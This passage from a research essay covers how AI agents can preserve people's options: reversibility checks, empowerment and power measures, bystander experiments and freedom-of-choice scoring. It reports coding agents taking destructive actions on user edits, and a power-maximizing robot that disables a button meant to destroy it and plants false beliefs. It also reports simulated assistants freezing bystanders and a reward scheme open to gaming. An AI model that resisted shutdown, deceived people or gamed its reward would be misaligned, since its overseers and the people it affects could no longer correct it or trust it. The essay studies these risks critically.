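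OpenAI uses a related signal in its commercial coding agents. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that earlier models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. The new model scored 0.75 for avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.70 and 0.66 for two earlier models. The models also differed in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole gain.

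Reverting a user's edits is like taking the sushi off the belt, because the agent undoes a change someone else chose to make. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training, with added instructions to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra (2026) reports that the model is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data.

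These signals need no model of future states, but they protect only what somebody thought to list. Many losses come from misunderstanding. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, ambiguous requests led to unauthorized actions 38.8% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the other kinds of trap. The remedy is to ask the user, but none of the models trained in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

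### Checking whether an action can be undone

Other recent work checks each action just before the agent takes it. *POLAR* (2026) scores each tool call, meaning a command the agent sends to other software, by how fully later actions could reverse it. The system's catalogue of tools assigns each call a weight. A call that can be reversed exactly scores the full weight, and one that can be only partly reversed scores a fraction of it. Calls that are irreversible or have effects outside the system score zero, and POLAR blocks calls that score too low. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) has developers declare in advance how reversible each tool is, so that a fixed program can classify calls without consulting a language model. People still have to write and review those declarations.

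Whether an agent can undo an action may also depend on luck. If the agent at the education centre cancels a class, it might be able to restore it by writing to everyone enrolled, if the room is still free. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) separates the lowest cost at which an action might be reversed from the cost of reversing it reliably, and proposes that an agent ask a person first if it has no reliable way to reverse the action at an acceptable cost. This is better than a rule that considers only whether an action can be reversed, because an option that would take months to restore is unavailable to someone who needs it next week.

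Scoring every irreversible action as zero has the same flaw as the old unreachability measure, because deleting a spare copy and deleting the only copy can get the same score. *CASEL* (2026) avoids this by weighting an action's risk by its consequences as well as its reversibility. In a simulation, giving the riskiest actions the most scrutiny roughly halved severe side effects compared with scrutinizing the actions the agent was least sure about. The simulation relied on assumptions about how well each kind of check works, so the result doesn't predict performance in real use.

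A builder can also make more actions reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. Agents found and reverted hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject it. Where this approach is available, it is probably preferable to a penalty, but it cannot undo actions that affect more than files, such as sending an email or ending a lease.

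### States, reach and inaction

Every version of the penalty depends on which states or tasks the designer counts. If the education centre's model listed welding as three states, for beginner, intermediate and advanced courses, giving up the workshop would make four of the six states unreachable, and the penalty would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 although nothing else had changed. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them and learning the weights from human feedback. If that feedback consists of past choices without a record of the options people had, the weights will be lowest for the options they never had.

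The penalty also measures what the system can reach, which may differ greatly from what a person can reach. If the agent doubles the fee for the bookkeeping course, it can halve it again in one step, so every course stays reachable for the agent and the undiscounted penalty is zero. But a woman who can't pay the new fee can no longer take the course. Conversely, an agent that hands control of the timetable back to the staff can be penalized for losing access to many states, even though the staff have gained options. To count the woman's loss and the staff's gain, a designer needs measures of what people themselves can reach.

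Finally, the stepwise baseline never penalizes doing nothing, whatever the consequences. The 2020 paper accepts this deliberately, on the grounds that an agent doesn't cause the bad outcomes that would have happened without it. That is reasonable for a robot that should avoid breaking vases, but much less so for a system that already controls what people can choose. The course app's filter on late classes kept first aid off the woman's screen. Leaving the filter in place is inaction, so the app would receive no penalty for continuing to hide the course, and under an absolute penalty it could even be penalized for showing it to her.

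## Measuring options from the side of the people affected

A measure of a person's options has to start from what she can bring about herself, because a penalty based on what an AI agent can reach may miss what she has lost. One approach calculates, in bits, how much her actions influence what happens next. Another estimates how likely she would be to achieve each of many possible goals if she pursued it.

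### Effective empowerment

Effective empowerment is how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define it as the mutual information between a person's next few actions and the state that follows them:

E = Σ P(a) P(s′ | a) log₂( P(s′ | a) / P(s′) ), where the sum runs over every sequence of actions a and every resulting state s′

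P(a) is how often the person takes actions a, P(s′ | a) is the chance that those actions lead to state s′, and P(s′) is the overall chance of s′. The result is the average amount an observer would learn about the outcome by finding out what the person did. If her actions make no difference, every ratio in the formula is 1 and the total is zero.

Suppose the education centre has a panel with four buttons for booking a room. A woman presses each button equally often unless the table gives different frequencies.

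| What happens | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|
| Each button books a different room | 2 bits |
| Two of the buttons book the same room | 1.5 bits |
| All four buttons book the same room | 0 bits |
| Each button books a different room, but she presses the first 97% of the time and the others 1% each | 0.24 bits |

The last row shows what "effective" means. The original measure, empowerment, uses whichever pattern of actions would give the highest result, so it would still be 2 bits. The effective version uses the person's actual behaviour. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced this version for the practical reason that a system only has data on how people currently behave.

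That convenience comes with a serious drawback for a system meant to serve freedom. A person who fasts without ever wavering always takes the same action, so her effective empowerment over eating is zero, the same as a starving person's. Taken literally, effective empowerment therefore repeats the mistake that an option record is meant to prevent. The original measure distinguishes the two cases, giving 1 bit for the person who could eat and zero for the person who couldn't.

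In Yang and colleagues' program, the person takes each possible first action equally often, and then everyone moves at random. This measures what her first action could change, regardless of what she usually does. A builder should do something similar and record which behaviour the score assumes.

### When a state stays reachable but not through her

Empowerment can detect a loss that relative reachability misses. Suppose the centre runs the same class on Tuesdays and Thursdays. The woman used to choose her day and asked for each equally often. An agent then takes over the timetable and assigns people to days by coin toss, whatever they ask for.

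| | Chance of Tuesday if she asks for Tuesday | Chance of Tuesday if she asks for Thursday | Reachability of each day for the agent | Her effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 bit |
| The agent assigns | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 bits |

The agent can still put her in either class, so the penalty for lost reachability is zero. She may even get the class she wanted. But her request no longer affects the outcome, so her empowerment falls to zero. If the agent followed her request three times in four and did the opposite otherwise, her empowerment would be 0.19 bits.

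Yang and colleagues point out that a state can remain accessible entirely because of other agents or outside forces. A measure of accessibility then shows no change, even though the person has lost control.

### Influence that serves no purpose

Empowerment has its own weakness, because it counts every kind of influence equally. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that a system maximizing empowerment can choose to give people something useless.

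In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. An assistant can give her either a board of seven switches that do nothing useful or a set of controls that let her attain whichever goal she wants. With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step. That gives 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, distinguishable histories, and her empowerment is 9 bits. With the useful controls, she can attain one of four goals at any of three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 histories and 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would give her the switches, leaving her unable to attain any of the four goals.

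*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* does prove a link between influence and getting what one wants. Over a long enough horizon, higher effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for a person's average reward. But the proof assumes that the rewards people might care about are spread evenly over all possible states. In the example, people would have to care as much about the position of a switch as about any of the four goals.

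Bits also don't measure whether people get what they ask for. If the "Spanish" button starts booking pottery and the "pottery" button starts booking Spanish, the outcome depends on her choice just as much as before, but she will get the wrong course every time until she works out that the buttons have been swapped.

### Scoring the goals a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid both problems by building their measure from goals. They take Sen's capability approach as their inspiration. The system needs a list of goals a person might have, but it doesn't try to find out which one she actually has. For each goal g, it calculates how likely she would be to attain it from state s:

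C(s, g) = 1 if g already holds, and otherwise γ · E[C(s′, g)]

Here s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor below one, so C is the chance of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. If events end without the goal being met, C is zero. A person's power is then

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, where the sum runs over every goal g on the list

The exponent ζ rewards reliability. Suppose ζ is 2, there is no discounting, and a woman's possible goals are to take a course in bookkeeping, Spanish or pottery. At first, the centre guarantees her a place on any of the three. Then Spanish and pottery become so popular that the centre allocates places on them by coin toss.

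| Goal | C² with guaranteed places | C² with two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Attend bookkeeping | 1 | 1 |
| Attend Spanish | 1 | 0.25 |
| Attend pottery | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 3 | 1.5 |
| Power, log₂ of the sum | 1.585 bits | 0.585 bits |

The coin tosses halve the sum, which reduces her power by exactly one bit. With an exponent of 1, the sum would have fallen only to 2, and her power only to 1 bit.

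Heitzig and Potham derive most of this formula from axioms. One axiom requires that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes count as more powerful than one who can choose between two gambles, so ζ must be above 1. Their main argument for setting ζ to 2 is symmetry, which is elegant but isn't evidence about how much people value reliability. Someone who can choose freely among four outcomes has 2 bits of power. If chance picks the outcome instead, with a probability of one quarter for each, they have −2 bits when ζ is 2.

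The measure distinguishes Sen's fasting person from his starving one. If the possible goals for tonight are to have eaten and not to have eaten, the fasting person could attain either and has 1 bit of power, while the starving person could attain only one and has zero. The fasting person's steady refusal to eat doesn't lower her score, because C depends on what would happen if she tried.

Calculating C requires a model of how people pursue goals, including the mistakes they make. Because of these mistakes, more options are not always better. If people follow the standard choice model with rationality β, and each option serves a different goal, the best number of options is (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), or about six when β and ζ are both 2. Beyond that number, people lose more by choosing wrongly more often than they gain from each extra option.

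A measure based on goals also helps with commitments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that a family with a new child has fewer places to go on holiday, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment might hinder people from having children. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a robot may ask someone to confirm an irreversible request, but it eventually obeys, because she could never attain that goal if the robot kept refusing. If people give the wrong command 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, it asks for confirmation once. The measure only reduces the problem, because the robot still counts the options she will lose afterwards.

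Heitzig and Potham also predict that, for most settings of the model, the robot would let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help. The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if that made their goals easier to achieve. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise total human power as measured. In a system meant to serve freedom, the effects are a strong reason not to maximize the measure without separate rules about honesty and shutdown.

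The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), includes one small experiment. In a gridworld, a locked door kept a simulated person from her goal, and the robot didn't know what that goal was. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This gave the person a new option, which an agent trained only with a penalty on lost options would have no reason to do.

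### Giving more weight to people with little power

An agent's actions often affect several people, so a designer has to decide how to combine their scores. Simple addition would let large gains for people with many options outweigh the loss of someone else's last one. Heitzig and Potham instead use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I), where the sum runs over every person's power I

The parameter ξ controls how much the measure favours people with little power. When ξ is 1 and every option is certain, the sum adds up one divided by each person's number of options, and a larger sum means a lower P. Giving a second option to a woman who has one lowers the sum by 0.5, while giving an eleventh to a woman who has ten lowers it by about 0.009, so an extra option counts about 55 times as much for the first woman.

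The formula can also protect a person's last real choice. Suppose two women each have two options, or 1 bit. With ξ at 1, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5, or 1. If one loses an option, her term alone is 1, so no gain for the other can make up for the loss.

But the protection depends on how many people gain. With three women and the same ξ, one can lose her last choice if the other two each go from two options to more than four. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against gains for up to 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with 1 bit each. Protecting one person against gains for a thousand others therefore requires a ξ of about 10. At that setting, a person with two options adds about a thousand times as much to the sum as a person with four, so the agent would give little weight to anyone but the worst off. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme,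 and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

### An assistant that leaves decisions to the person

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to a language model that suggests code as a person types. Such assistants often begin usefully but then make choices that belong to the programmer, who has to find and undo them. Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to write only the predictable part and stop when a decision comes up.

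The method starts with finished programs. It cuts each one at a random point and asks a language model how likely the text after the cut is, given the text before it. The assistant then learns to write the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

Suppose the model gives the next four words probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The probability of the whole continuation is then 0.95 after one word, 0.90 after two, 0.81 after three and 0.24 after four. With η at 0.32, this probability has to stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the person.

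The method relates to empowerment because an action can't carry more information about the future than it contains. If everyone can predict the next word, a person who types it has almost no influence on the rest of the program. But a word can be hard to predict and still be trivial, such as an arbitrary variable name, so the method may leave people some choices that don't matter.

The training data consisted of 4,138 programming problems, each with a solution attempted by another language model, so nobody had to rate suggestions. In simulations where a language model played the programmer, one version of the assistant more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative. Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random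 order. The comparison assistant was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per suggestion.

| | Trained to leave decisions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

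The preference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015), but the finding that 61% of participants found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant could be. People accepted a larger share of the trained assistant's suggestions, but it made fewer of them. Multiplying the averages gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person for the trained assistant and 21 for the comparison. The trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long, and Ellis and colleagues suspect that people accept short suggestions more readily.

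The study is good evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. It is weaker evidence about freedom, because it didn't measure how many decisions people made or whether their programs came closer to what they wanted. People's preferences are a doubtful substitute for those measures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that systems optimized for short-term satisfaction may eventually undermine people's power.

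Another risk is that the assistant will make decisions it should leave to the person. The language model estimates what people usually write, so a choice that nearly everyone makes the same way counts as predictable. If 97% of people who start a booking form choose the standard course, a similar assistant would fill that in for everyone, and the other 3% could change it only if they noticed. A builder who extends the method beyond code should list the decisions that an assistant must always leave to the person, however easy they are to predict.

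### When helping one person costs another

A bystander is a person affected by an AI system that is not working for them. For example, an assistant that reserves every good meeting room for a manager reduces her colleagues' options, and its logs may contain nothing about those colleagues. Yang and colleagues used simulations to test how often assistants reduce bystanders' options.

Each simulation placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walked towards goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. One kind of assistant maximized the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with it. Neither got a reward for helping the bystander. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of abilities, and counted those in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that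 acted randomly.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence, assistant maximizing the user's empowerment | Bystander lost influence, assistant inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The range of 27% to 96% shows that the harm depends heavily on what the assistant is trying to do. For assistants confined to nearby boxes, the difference between the two objectives could be chance. For more capable assistants, the difference was large. Greater ability did not always mean more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. The other assistant's estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed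 that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to use freezing.

The bystander lost influence in other ways too. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no need to go there. This counts as a loss only because the comparison was with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box. There would be no loss compared with an assistant that did nothing.

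The experiment shows that an assistant can take options from one person while helping another, without being told to do so. The rates come from crowded grids, and the program that generated the layouts deliberately started the user in a spot that boxes could block, so they don't estimate how often real assistants harm bystanders. They also don't measure how much influence each bystander lost.

Yang and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested it on 110 new layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that considered only the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. Compared with that assistant, the joint one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the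 user reached significantly fewer.

Whether that loss is acceptable depends on whose interests the assistant should serve, and weighting everyone equally is only one option. Suppose an action raises the user from 3 bits to 4 and lowers a bystander from 1 bit to 0. The sum stays at 4 bits, so the action doesn't change the joint objective. If these bits are used as each person's power in Heitzig and Potham's formula, with ξ at 1, the result falls from 0.68 to −0.09, so an agent using the formula would avoid the action. Yang and colleagues didn't test a weighting of this kind, but it would suit a system that should help its user without leaving anyone else with no choice.

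A designer also has to know who the bystanders are and what they can do. Yang and colleagues note that this may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders. A booking agent could at least check how many places or rooms remain for other people before it takes one.

### What the scores depend on

Different measures can rank the same states differently even under favourable conditions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 simple environments in which every outcome was a possible goal and no control was scrambled. They ranked 50 states in each by empowerment and by a score that rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure, and the average rank correlation was only 0.58. A builder should therefore choose a measure based on what it counts rather than how easy it is to compute.

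Measures based on goals depend on how the goals are listed. Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals may appear in many more variations than others, which distorts the score just as listing welding as three states distorts the reachability penalty. They suggest making every possible state a goal so that nobody has to write a list, but the score then depends on how finely the system's model divides the world into states.

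An unweighted list also treats trivial and vital goals alike. A choice of ten ringtones adds as much as a choice of ten jobs, if people are certain to get whichever they choose. Multiplying each goal's term by its importance would correct this. Heitzig and Potham describe a version that uses the system's changing beliefs about which goals people have. But a system that learned those beliefs from people's choices, without a record of their options, would again undervalue the options they never had. It would be safer to start with weights based on what people say they need, such as the public's views on necessities in the deprivation surveys.

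The model of human behaviour matters just as much. If it wrongly assumes that a woman can drive, it will count a course forty kilometres away as attainable and give her a high score even though she stays at home. Most tests can't expose such errors because the people in them are simulated too. Apart from the 18-person coding study, all the experiments with these measures described here used small simulated worlds. *Who's in Charge?* uses real conversations and concludes that AI assistants have meaningful potential to disempower people. It recommends interviews and records that span several sessions, since the effects may build up over time.

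Logs can provide a partial check. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to use two figures: how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and how often they would attain a goal by chance. From these they calculate

d = p log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

where p is the success rate and q the chance rate. The result is a minimum for how much outcomes reveal about which goal people were pursuing. If there are four equally likely goals and each session satisfies one on average, q is 0.25. A success rate of 90% gives 1.37 bits, 50% gives 0.21, and 25% gives zero, because people then do no better than chance. The success rate has to stay beside the score, since a system that always delivered the wrong thing would score 0.42 bits.

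To calculate p, a builder has to know what people were trying to do. The stored requests and survey answers can supply this, but they leave out people who gave up before asking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the score to monitor a system, not to train it, because rewarding a system for its score corrupts the score.

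## Turning the records into one training signal

Training adjusts a system to raise a number. An option record contains lists, probabilities and people's answers, so a builder has to decide how much each menu is worth before training on it. Economists have proposed several rules for this, which give different results even for very small menus.

### Count the options, or value the best one?

The simplest rule is to count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to rank menus this way:

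- Any menu with a single option gives the same freedom as any other.
- Two options give more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

The proof starts with {Spanish} and {pottery}, which tie because each contains one option. Adding bookkeeping to both preserves the tie, so {bookkeeping, Spanish} ties with {bookkeeping, pottery}. Repeating this shows that all menus of the same size tie, and a longer menu beats a shorter one because every extra option adds freedom.

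Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting options a "naive principle". In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) quotes their admission that the axiom about adding options ignores how similar the options are. For example, a Thursday Spanish class adds little for someone who already has one on Tuesdays, but counting gives it as much credit as a class in a new subject.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the result mainly to the axiom about single options. Even with weaker versions of the other two axioms, the only rules left are to count options up to some limit or to treat all menus alike. Klemisch-Ahlert points out that under the single-option axiom, a life with enough food and basic liberties would count the same as starvation under severe restrictions. Without it, a designer can give each option its own weight and add up the weights, but somebody has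 to choose those weights.

Another rule scores a menu by the value of its best option. This suits someone who knows what she wants and will pick it, but it gives the whole menu the same score as that one option alone. If a woman's best option is to fast, her score stays the same when the food runs out, so the rule doesn't distinguish fasting from starving.

### Allowing for wants that may change

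People don't always know what they will want. In 1979 the economist David Kreps analysed why someone in that position would prefer a larger menu, and in 1995 Kenneth Arrow applied the idea to freedom. In Foster's account of Arrow's version, the score is the expected value of the best option:

score(A) = Σ pⱼ × max uⱼ(a), where the sum runs over every set of wants j the person might have, and the maximum over every option a in menu A

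Here pⱼ is the probability that she will have wants j, and uⱼ(a) is the value of option a to her if she does.

Suppose a woman wants to keep the accounts for her sister's shop, but there is an even chance that by spring she will be planning to move to Spain instead. If she stays with the shop, bookkeeping is worth 5 to her, Spanish 1 and pottery 2. If she moves, bookkeeping is worth 1, Spanish 4 and pottery 2.

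| Menu | Number of options | Best option, given what she wants today | Expected best option in spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, Spanish, pottery | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Bookkeeping, Spanish | 2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Bookkeeping, pottery | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Spanish, pottery | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bookkeeping | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Removing pottery from the full menu lowers the count but not the expected best, because pottery isn't her favourite in either case. Removing Spanish lowers the expected best by a full point, although she would not notice the loss today.

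These scores assume that she can wait until spring to choose. If she has to enrol now, the full menu is worth only 3, the average value of bookkeeping, so being able to decide later is worth 1.5 to her. Foster discusses this dependence on timing. It is a good reason for an option record to include the date by which people must choose.

Foster also shows that counting options and valuing a menu by its best option are two extremes of the expected-best method. If the designer knows exactly what a person wants, the method values a menu by its best option. If every ranking of the options is equally likely, and an option's value is the number of options it beats or ties with, the method ranks menus by size. Real cases lie in between, which favours the expected best as a general rule.

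A builder who already uses the standard choice model can calculate a version of it easily:

score(A) = (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β r(c)), where the sum runs over every c in A

Apart from a constant, the formula equals the expected value of the best option if the randomness in the model represents wants that vary from one occasion to the next. If the randomness represents mistakes, extra options can do harm, as they do in Heitzig and Potham's model. The formula also gives a higher score to menus with duplicates. At β = 1, a menu of two identical classes scores 0.69 higher than a menu with one of them, so a builder should merge near-copies before applying the formula.

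The main weakness of the expected best is that somebody has to supply the probabilities and values. If the values are learned from past choices without a record of the menus, they will again be too low for the options people lacked. A single number can also hide real differences between menus. In the table, bookkeeping alone ties with Spanish and pottery at 3, but bookkeeping is far better if she stays, and Spanish and pottery if she moves. Foster's ranking puts one menu above another only if it is at least as good whatever the person turns out to want, and strictly better in some case, so it leaves these two unranked. Training needs a single number, but an evaluator could use Foster's ranking to find the cases in which that number depends on someone's guess about the future.

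### Letting a person's taste for variety decide

Some people want one excellent option and others value having a range. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, propose a score that takes this difference into account. They describe each option by how well it does in several areas of life, such as income and free time. An option with the scores (10, 3) is very good in one area and poor in the other. The formula is

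score(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, taken over every combination of scores a that some option in A matches or exceeds

v is the value the person gives to a combination, and φ expresses how she weighs quality against range. Squaring v gives the most valuable combinations much more weight, while taking its square root gives relatively more weight to modest ones.

Their example compares three menus. Each option has two scores, and its value v is the sum of the two. Menu A has one option, (10, 3). Menu B has eight, from (1, 8) to (8, 1), each with v = 9. Menu C has two, (2, 10) and (5, 5).

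| Menu | Score with φ = √v | Score with φ = v | Score with φ = v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one excellent option | 74.03 | 195 | 1,540 |
| B, eight moderate options | 83.95 | 204 | 1,302 |
| C, two good options | 83.55 | 210 | 1,475.8 |

The numbers can be compared only within a column. Each menu ranks first in one column, so the best menu depends on the person's own view of freedom. A designer who applied a single φ to everybody would impose one such view.

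The method isn't ready to use in a product. Fayard and colleagues leave how to determine a person's φ to future work. Their general algorithm also takes the options that no other option beats and goes through every subset of them. That means more than a million calculations for 20 such options, although a much faster method exists for two areas of life.

An option that is no better than another in any area adds nothing to the score. Fayard and colleagues give the example of hopping to work on one leg when you can already walk. Ignoring such options is reasonable only if the list of areas is complete. If the list includes nourishment but not religious observance, eating counts as better than fasting, and the score doesn't fall when a person loses the chance to fast.

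### 600 people who are not on a course

All of these rules require the builder to know which options people had. The invented case below shows how a log, two lotteries and a question can help the builder find out.

Suppose 600 users of the course app are not taking its bookkeeping course. A learning system that is given only their choices, and assumes the course was an option for everyone, will record 600 refusals. It will infer that no obstacle stopped anyone who would otherwise have taken the course.

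The menu log shows that the app never displayed the course to 400 of them. The other 200 saw it and declined. The builder then runs a take-up comparison on the 400 by showing the course to a random half. Of those 200, 60 enrol (30%), compared with 10 of the 200 who have to find it on their own (5%). The gap of 25 percentage points, applied to all 400, suggests that about 100 people wanted the course but missed it because the app didn't show it to them.

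The app also asks the 200 decliners why they said no. Fifty name the fee, and 150 say they don't want the course. The builder waives the fee for a random half of those 150, and 15 of the 75 enrol (20%). None of the other 75 do. Applied to all 150, that rate suggests the fee had kept out about 30 people who said they didn't want the course.

| Group | People | Evidence | Estimated number blocked |
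|---|---|---|---|
| App never displayed the course | 400 | Display lottery, 30% against 5% | 100 |
| Declined and named the fee | 50 | Their own answers | 50 |
| Declined and said they didn't want it | 150 | Fee lottery, 20% against none | 30 |
| Total | 600 | | 180 |

Luck in the two draws alone gives the total a margin of about 31 either way. The estimate also depends on several assumptions.

- Seeing the course neither persuaded people to take something they didn't want nor put anyone off. Persuasion would make the figure of 100 too high, and putting people off would make it too low.
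- The 50 people who named the fee would enrol without it. Nobody tested this, and some may have named the price out of politeness. If only 30 of them would enrol, the total falls to 160. The builder could check by including them in the fee lottery.
- The waiver removed an obstacle. A well-off woman who would pay £20 for the course but not £100 isn't blocked, because she simply thinks it is worth less than it costs. To separate the two cases, the builder could give some people the amount of the fee in cash and leave the course at full price. Those who then enrol had lacked the money, and those who keep the cash had something they wanted or needed more.
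- The course has enough places for everyone.
- The log is accurate. If some of the 400 had already seen the course on a poster and rejected it, they belong with the decliners.

### Why the other 420 may not be free

Subtracting 180 from 600 leaves 420 people, who should not all be recorded as having freely declined. They fall into three groups.

At the comparison group's 5% rate, about 20 of the 400 would have found the course and enrolled without help, so they clearly had the option.

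About 280 people would not enrol even after the app showed them the course, but the display lottery left the fee in place, so they would still have had to pay. The fee blocked an estimated 80 of the 200 decliners, or 40%. If it blocks the same share of the 280, that adds 112 people, for a total of 292, nearly half of the original 600. This is only a guess, because the app had probably shown the course first to users predicted to like it. A better design would divide the 400 into three groups: one that sees the course at full price, one that sees it free and one that sees nothing new.

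The remaining 120 or so said they didn't want the course and, judging by the lottery, would turn down a free place too. Many of them probably mean it, but the waiver removed only the fee, so other obstacles or adaptive preferences may still explain some of their refusals.

So 180 is better read as the number of people blocked by the two obstacles the builder tested, each on a different group. The builder should store it with that description, not as the number of people who lack freedom.

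### Correcting what the system infers

Training can use an estimate like this in three ways. The most modest is to correct the preferences a system infers from choices. The system leaves out the 400 people who never saw the course and the 50 who named the fee. The lottery suggests that one in five of the remaining 150 was blocked, so the system counts each of them as 0.8 of a refusal, for a total of 120 refusals instead of 600.

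Suppose another 60 people were already on the course before the trials began. In the standard choice model with β at 1, the course's value relative to not enrolling is ln(60/600), or −2.30, with the uncorrected data and ln(60/120), or −0.69, with the corrected data. The typical user still prefers not to enrol, but the odds against enrolling fall from 10:1 to 2:1. If the app chose whom to show the course to, the learner also needs propensity weights.

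The correction requires no judgement about how much freedom is worth, and it fits into existing training methods. Mistakes in it lead to some poor recommendations but give the system nothing to exploit. But the correction changes only the system's estimates of what people want. If an app correctly infers that people want a course they can't afford, the correction doesn't train it to look for a cheaper one.

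### Rewarding options gained

A designer can supply that reason by paying the system for improving people's menus:

reward = task reward + w × (menu score afterwards − menu score before)

The weight w sets how much the designer will give up elsewhere for a better menu. When the score is the expected best, adding Spanish to a menu of bookkeeping and pottery earns w × 1, while adding a second pottery class earns nothing. If the score were the number of options, both additions would earn the same.

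The bracket has to include losses as well as gains. The changes over a whole run then add up to the final score minus the starting score, so a system gets no net reward for taking an option away and giving it back. If the designer rewarded only gains, a system could cancel and restore a course every week and collect a reward for each restoration.

Of the three uses, only this one gives a system a reason to create options people never had. The penalties on shrinking options don't reward this and can even discourage it. This use is also the riskiest, because the system will exploit any error in the score. If the score credits every course on the screen, the easiest way to earn the reward is to list courses nobody can reach.

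### Limiting options lost

The designer can instead set a limit on losses and let the system pursue its task within it:

maximize task reward, subject to lossₖ ≤ limitₖ for every area of life k

Suppose a change to the timetable would give 100 people a second course but take away the only course 30 others can afford. A reward that adds up everyone's options would rise by 70. A limit of zero on the number of people who lose their last affordable course would rule out the change, however many others gained.

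London and Heidari (2023) give a moral argument for such limits in *Beneficent Intelligence*, which applies the capability approach to AI systems. They hold that people have a right to a basic minimum in each of several areas of life. They also object to measuring everything in a person's life on a single scale of value, since this implies that anything may be traded for anything else. Separate limits for each area address that objection better than a single reward does.

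However, London and Heidari don't intend their model for automatic compliance checks, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if anyone tries to use it that way. A limit may therefore work best as a trigger that stops the system and refers the decision to a person. The limit should also allow for uncertainty. The fee lottery's estimate of 30 people has a margin of about 14, so an agent that proposes to end the waiver should plan for 44 people losing the course.

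A limit on losses is harder to game than a reward because adding trivial options doesn't help the system meet it. But the limit doesn't help the 180 people in the example. They were blocked before the system acted, so leaving them blocked doesn't count as a loss.

A cautious builder would start with the correction, then add limits on the losses that matter most. A reward for gains should come last, with a small weight, once an evaluator has confirmed that the score rises only when people can do more.

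### Checks for an evaluator

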